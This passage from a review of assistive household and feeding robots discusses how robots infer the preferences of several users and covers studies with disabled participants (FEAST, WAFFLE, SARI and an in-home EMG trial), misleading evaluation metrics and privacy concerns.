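Ruth and Omar might each have a consistent preference that matches their values, and still disagree about how to load the dishwasher they share. Newman points out that a robot cannot load one dishwasher to please two people with different preferences, but still has to load it. Suppose Ruth and Omar rate the possible layouts as follows.

| Layout | Ruth | Omar | Total |
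|---|---|---|---|
| By material | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| By size | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Half and half | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Alternating each night (average) | 6 | 5.5 | 11.5 |

A robot that maximises the total will load by material every night, as Ruth prefers, so Omar never gets his way. Alternating between the two layouts is better for both of them than mixing the layouts, and seems fairer than always choosing Ruth's.

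Adding their scores also assumes that both use the same scale. If Omar's scores were doubled, loading by size would win by 20 to 14. The robot can't tell from their behaviour which scale is right, because Ruth will seem to care more than Omar if she is just more careful.

Corrections can mislead the robot too if it doesn't record who made them. If Ruth moves a glass bowl to the bottom rack one night and Omar moves it back up the next, the two corrections cancel out under Newman's update rule. The robot then learns that the household has no preference about the bowl, even though Ruth and Omar have conflicting ones. If Ruth is at home more often, her corrections will outnumber his, and the robot will load by material even though nobody decided that it should.

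### Who counts as the person assisted

The conflict is harder to settle when people have different roles. Newman and colleagues call a person whose goals the robot serves a "target of assistance" and anyone else involved an "interactant". A classroom robot should follow the curriculum if the teacher is the target, but it might spend the lesson on whatever interests the pupil if the pupil is the target.

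A stroke can leave patients unable to give the social signals that a doctor expects, which may bias the doctor against them. A robot could avoid this by collecting the medical information instead, but Newman notes that nobody asks whether the patient would still prefer to talk to the doctor.

Leo might want to steer the fork himself, however long it takes, while his carer needs dinner to be over by seven and his therapist wants him to practise with his weaker arm. If the carer is the only target, the robot should feed Leo as quickly as is safe, and Leo becomes an interactant rather than a target. If all three are targets, there may be no way to satisfy them all. Newman sees no general technical solution, but asks designers to list everyone whose goals the robot serves and to consider openly where those goals conflict.

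If Leo can make his own decisions, the robot should by default try to infer what he wants, since he could also refuse the exercises if a human therapist proposed them. The carer's limited time matters too, but Leo and the carer should negotiate that themselves, and the robot shouldn't settle it by inference. If Leo could not judge a danger such as choking, someone else would need clear authority over that risk, but not over the whole meal.

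A robot will not learn this arrangement from behaviour alone. The carer fills the cupboards, sets out the plates and moves whatever the robot puts in the wrong place, while Leo only pushes a joystick a few times. If the robot gives every action equal weight, it will mostly learn what the carer wants. Its designers therefore have to decide whose behaviour counts for which decisions before it starts learning.

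## Whether the methods hold up with disabled users and in homes

Researchers have tested most of these methods on simulated people or on participants who could have done the task without a robot. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues report that most studies of gaze control recruit non-disabled people, partly because disabled participants are hard to find and to bring to a laboratory. They also cite evidence that disabled and non-disabled people experience the same controls differently.

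Researchers and disabled people also have different priorities. In a review that Fischer-Janzen and colleagues cite, most researchers worked on mobility and eating, while people who need assistance wanted help with going out, managing money, housework, preparing meals, bathing and dressing. Another team analysed videos of everyday life and found that picking things up, opening doors and using switches mattered most, but its participants had given different priorities in a survey.

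A few projects have worked with disabled users. Jonnavittula and colleagues ran a pilot of SARI with one person who regularly operates robot arms. For *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) collected comments on a robot from people with paralysis. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot whose users can change how it feeds them. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) describes one that infers when someone is ready for the next bite. For *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) took a mobile robot to the home of a man whose arms and legs are paralysed. The table compares these projects with some of the earlier studies.

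| Study | Participants | Setting | Extent | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLR-HAC | Simulated | Simulation | 20 rounds | Correct placements |
| Kim and colleagues | 30 simulated | Simulation | 50 or 100 ratings each | How well the behaviour suited each user |
| DegustaBot | 199 recruited online | On screen | Five table settings each | Match with the person's own layout |
| Javdani and colleagues, eating | 23 non-disabled | Laboratory | 20 attempts each | Time, input, control, preference |
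| Jonnavittula and colleagues, main studies | 20 non-disabled | Laboratory | Dozens of attempts each | Time, input, robot's confidence |
| Jonnavittula and colleagues, pilot | One disabled | Laboratory arm, operated remotely | One hour | Input, conflict with the user, robot's confidence |
| Shankar and colleagues | Ten disabled | Videos of a robot | Up to 30 minutes per method | Time, workload |
| Padmanabha and colleagues, comparison | 15 non-disabled | Laboratory | 18 trials each | Timing, workload, control |
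| Padmanabha and colleagues, home | Two disabled | Home | 12 bites each | Timing, workload, control |
| Jenamani and colleagues | Two disabled | Home | Three meals each | Success, interventions, workload, control |
| Yang and colleagues | One disabled | Home | 12 days | Time, recognition of commands, workload |

Studies closer to everyday life involve fewer people. The home studies list five participants in total but probably involved only three people, because both of WAFFLE's home users had used FEAST before and have the same conditions as FEAST's two users. No study in the table lasted longer than 12 days, so none shows whether a robot can keep up with preferences that change over months.

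Most of the disabled participants also gave the robot explicit instructions or comments. Only SARI's pilot and WAFFLE tested whether a robot could use disabled people's actions during the task to infer what they wanted.

The table includes only some of the studies. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), for example, describes tests of a feeding robot with nine non-disabled people, eight people whose disabilities made it hard to eat unaided, and one man with quadriplegia at home. But Nanavati (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, finds that studies typically examine parts of a system in controlled laboratories, leaving a gap in research on whole meals in other settings.

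### What happened when disabled users tried them

SARI's pilot user operated a laboratory arm over a live video link, using a wheelchair joystick to click buttons on a screen. After 15 minutes of practice, they dropped a lemon into a pan and poured from a soup can without assistance, with SARI, and with CASA, a competing method. The user made six attempts, enough for one at each task under each condition. Both methods reduced the share of time the user spent steering, and SARI rarely moved the arm against the user's commands.

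However, the robot had already learned both tasks from expert demonstrations, so the pilot didn't test whether SARI could learn a new task from this user or hand back control when it didn't recognise a task.

Shankar and colleagues asked which way of expressing preferences is least tiring. Their ten participants watched videos of a robot fetching things for a meal, then gave their views on its speed, its distance from them and how often it should announce what it was doing. They did this in three ways:

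| Method | Average time | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Choosing settings for seven situations |
| Comparisons | Stopped at 30 min | Choosing between pairs of robot behaviours |
| Free comments | 6 min 16 s | Saying or typing anything, 73 words on average |

A full set of comparisons has 153 pairs, but people completed only about 41 before the time limit. At that rate, all 153 would have taken almost two hours. The team included every pair because preferences can depend on combinations. Someone may like a fast robot and a silent robot but find a fast, silent one startling. A method that picked the most informative pairs would need fewer, though the team doubts it would need few enough.

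Giving free comments took longer than filling in the questionnaire, but people found it less mentally and physically demanding. A language model then combined each person's comments with their medical background and inferred rules, such as keeping a greater distance when approaching from the side. Two experts checked all 42 inferred preferences and found that the robot's final rules matched them. The participants generally approved of the rules, and three occupational therapists judged them safe.

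The robot never acted on these rules, though. People only commented on videos of it, in which a researcher controlled its arm. The team didn't compare the rules with ones derived from the questionnaire. The study is therefore good evidence that exhaustive comparisons are too tiring for these users, but not that free comments lead to better assistance.

The FEAST team first interviewed 21 people who need help with eating. The interviewees made 46 kinds of request, which often conflicted, so a robot with average settings would suit few of them. One person wanted the robot to be as fast as possible, while another had a breathing tube in the throat and had to eat slowly. One wanted the robot to choose the bites when there was company. Another said that pressing a switch and waiting would make them feel "like I'm no longer in control".

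The robot feeding system FEAST lets people request changes in ordinary language, which a language model turns into new settings within fixed safety limits. By the team's own count, it can handle 36 of 46 kinds of request. Two disabled co-authors, one with multiple sclerosis and one with a spinal cord injury, each ate three meals with it at home. The robot picked up food in 106 of 122 attempts and delivered it to the mouth in 70 of 76. Researchers had to step in 18 times, including seven during the first meal.

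Both users said the robot gave them more control and independence than their human caregivers did. Their average workload ratings were 22 and 7 out of 100, below the benchmark of 37. But both had been helping to develop the system since 2022, so someone new to it might find it harder to use.

Some failures resulted from wrong assumptions about the user. When one user leaned forward to drink, the robot mistook the movement for the nod that meant "finished" and took the cup away too soon. The user then asked to confirm the end of each sip with a button, but the language model also applied the change to eating and mouth-wiping. The user found the mistake by asking the robot how it would now behave, then corrected it. A person who couldn't inspect what the robot had inferred would have had more trouble finding and correcting the mistake.

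FEAST also doesn't learn preferences from earlier meals. One user wanted more dip on potato wedges than on chicken, but the robot had only one setting for dip, so the user had to keep changing it. The same user suggested that the robot could propose settings based on a description of the occasion, since starting from scratch for each new occasion would be tiring.

### Inferring when someone wants a bite

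WAFFLE does infer something from natural behaviour. A motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone on the throat pick up head movements, chewing and talking. From one second of these signals, a model predicts the time until the next bite, $\hat y$. The robot moves towards the mouth only while

$$\hat y \le \tau$$

where the user chooses the threshold τ. If τ is 6 seconds and the model predicts a bite in 4, the arm advances. If Leo starts talking and the prediction rises to 8, it stops. A lower threshold makes the robot more cautious.

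Padmanabha and colleagues trained the model on 14 non-disabled people who were strapped into a wheelchair to limit their movement. Its predictions were off by 2.8 seconds on average, compared with 3.3 seconds when always predicting the average time. The improvement is small, but the robot can keep revising its prediction and stop on the way.

Fifteen other non-disabled people compared this method with one that fed them every 45 seconds and one that waited for them to open their mouths, and 13 preferred this method overall. But some found it badly timed in conversation, and one described it as "smothering me with food when I was hoping to talk". People also opened their mouths as the fork arrived, which made the robot stop. For the home trials, the team therefore had the robot finish the movement once it was within 5 cm of the mouth.

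Both home users considered the timing appropriate. The man with a spinal cord injury used the most cautious setting and said "I'm in control of the meal". The woman with multiple sclerosis chose the most assertive one. This difference suggests that even a good general model needs to be adjusted for each person, though the man tried only one setting. Neither user compared the method with another at home. Both could chew, talk and move their heads to some extent, so the trial doesn't show whether the method would work for someone with involuntary head movements.

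### What robots in homes learn about their owners

The man in the 12-day study had been paralysed for 19 years. He controlled Hello Robot's Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with an arm, by trying to move his wrists. Sleeves with 128 electrodes on each forearm detected his remaining muscle activity. These were deliberate commands, so the robot didn't have to infer his goal from them. When he needed help lining up the arm, he said which object he wanted.

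The system did have to learn what his muscle signals meant, and those signals changed. He spent about half an hour a day giving it new examples, and the researchers typically retrained it twice a day, mostly because the sleeves had slipped or their contact with the skin had changed. On one day he had not slept and missed several prompts. This is better evidence for continual adaptation than HARMONIC's single sessions, but the system was adapting to how he gave commands, not to what he preferred.

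He completed 11 kinds of task, including drinking from a cup and photographing his aquarium, which he had suggested. Each task took between two and 13 minutes. With practice alone, he became about 33 seconds faster at the drinking task each day. Fetching a drink from the kitchen took him 738 seconds without the robot's help and an average of 517 seconds with it, but that comparison is based on only three trials.

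The robot's help sometimes hindered the man. Once, it mistook a cup for its lid, and the task took 75 seconds longer than without help. The man learned to give more exact names, such as "energy drink" instead of "can". He also kept control of the route, because the robot moved forward only while he signalled it to, and his own turns overrode the planned ones.

*Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) reports that research on such mobile arms as assistive devices is scarce and that technical limitations still hinder the use of humanoid robots. Companies are nevertheless bringing household robots to market, including 1X's humanoid NEO, which costs $20,000 or $499 a month. In July, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported that NEO would reach American homes at the end of the year and that human operators would control it at first. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то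 пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) described it as on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) calls NEO's hands impressive but notes that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

Promotional videos are poor evidence of how much such robots do alone. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from robot makers. Three were labelled as showing autonomous operation, one was partly labelled, five were unlabelled, and one could not be checked.

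If an operator loads Ruth's dishwasher, the operator, not the robot, works out what she wants. Recordings of this work could teach a robot how to hold a wet glass, but they would show Ruth's preferences only if the operator knew and followed them. Similarly, video from thousands of other kitchens can teach a robot how people load plates and where plastic usually goes, but not that Ruth makes an exception for her lunch box. The robot model that completed nearly every task in *LIBERO-PeRM* while mostly ignoring preferences had learned how to do the tasks, but not how a particular person wanted them done.

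To show that a household robot learns about its owner, a company would have to report how often operators step in and whether the owner corrects the robot's choices less often after several months. Fewer corrections alone would not be enough, since the owner might have stopped bothering to correct it.

### How a robot can score better and help less

In a made-up example, Leo eats 20 bites with each of two robots. One waits until it can predict with fair confidence which piece of food he wants, while the other moves toward the most likely piece after his first push.

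| | Waits until it is fairly sure | Guesses early |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per bite | 20 s | 12 s |
| Time Leo spends steering per bite | 6 s | 1 s |
| Share of the time spent steering | 30% | 8% |
| Wrong morsels out of 20 | 1 | 8 |
| Total regret, at one point per wrong morsel | 1 | 8 |

The second robot is better on all three measures of time and input, but gives Leo the wrong food eight times. The share of time spent steering can be misleading even when both robots make the same choices. If the first robot slowed to 60 seconds per bite, Leo would wait three times as long for his food and still steer for 6 seconds, but the share would fall from 30% to 10%.

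Regret, or lost reward, does take the wrong morsels into account. But researchers can calculate it only if they know what the person wanted and how much they wanted it. That is easy to know in a simulation or when the researchers have assigned the goal. In Leo's kitchen they would have to ask him, and his answers might not cover everything he cares about.

A useless robot can also score well on accuracy. Padmanabha and colleagues compared WAFFLE's decisions to move or stop with those people had made when they controlled the robot themselves. WAFFLE matched 70% of those decisions with the best threshold for each person, while a robot that always moved would have matched 40%. A robot that never moved, and so never fed anyone, would therefore have matched 60%, ten points below WAFFLE.

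Measures of burden depend on people's own ratings, which do not always match the time a task takes. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, people took longer to comment freely than to fill in the questionnaire but found commenting less demanding. Low burden also doesn't guarantee good help, since a robot that never asks Leo anything demands little of him but may bring the wrong food.

How much control people say they have is also different from how much they steer. Both WAFFLE users gave it the highest rating for control when they ate alone, even though they did not steer the arm at all. But in the earlier eating study, many people complained about full autonomy because it chose their marshmallow for them. People may care more about deciding what happens and when than about directing each movement. A useful trial would therefore record wrong outcomes and the person's sense of control as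 well as time and input, and include a question about what the person would have liked the robot to do differently.

### The price of being observed

A robot that infers what people want from ordinary behaviour has to record that behaviour, and much of what it records will have nothing to do with the task. Leo's eye tracker records where he looks even when he is not choosing food. A camera in Ruth's kitchen also films Omar and anyone who visits. FEAST needs a safety check because its camera could mistake a caregiver standing behind the user for the user. An earlier system for timing bites at shared meals used three cameras and a set of microphones in the middle of the dining table, so it recorded the other diners too.

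Designers can collect less data from users. WAFFLE doesn't use camera images, mainly so that it works with different robots and seating positions. Its developers call its sensors privacy-preserving because the throat microphone doesn't record sounds in the room, but it still picks up the wearer's voice. Without the microphone, the share of matching decisions fell only from 70% to 68%. Some users might reasonably prefer slightly worse timing to wearing a microphone.

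Processing the data inside the home would keep recordings off a company's servers, and some methods need little computing power. SARI ran on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor and stored each interaction in 72 kilobytes, so a year of records at 50 interactions a day would take up about 1.3 gigabytes. Other methods rely on large models that companies host. Shankar and colleagues, for example, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to interpret people's comments together with details such as their diagnosis and mobility aids.

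Local processing doesn't protect people's privacy from others in the household. If Leo's carer can open the robot's records, the carer can see what he ate and who visited him. Local processing also doesn't give visitors a say in whether the robot films them. And footage has to leave the home when a remote operator controls the robot, because the operator needs to see the room. Mielnik notes that NEO's use of operators has raised doubts about privacy.

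People should also be able to withdraw their consent. If Ruth's robot stores her preferences in a separate table, as BLR-HAC does, it can delete the table. But if the manufacturer has used her corrections to train a model for thousands of households, deleting the recordings will not remove their influence on that model. The manufacturer would have to retrain the model without her data or find another way to remove that influence. Before she agrees, Ruth should know whether her data will be kept separate or used to train a shared model.

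Leo is in a weaker position than Ruth because he depends on the robot. If refusing the eye tracker means he can't eat until his carer arrives, he is not really free to refuse it. So the robot should still feed him when he uses only the joystick, even if that takes longer. His carer may also find it hard to object to being filmed at work, so before the robot is installed, Leo and the carer should agree on when the cameras will be off.
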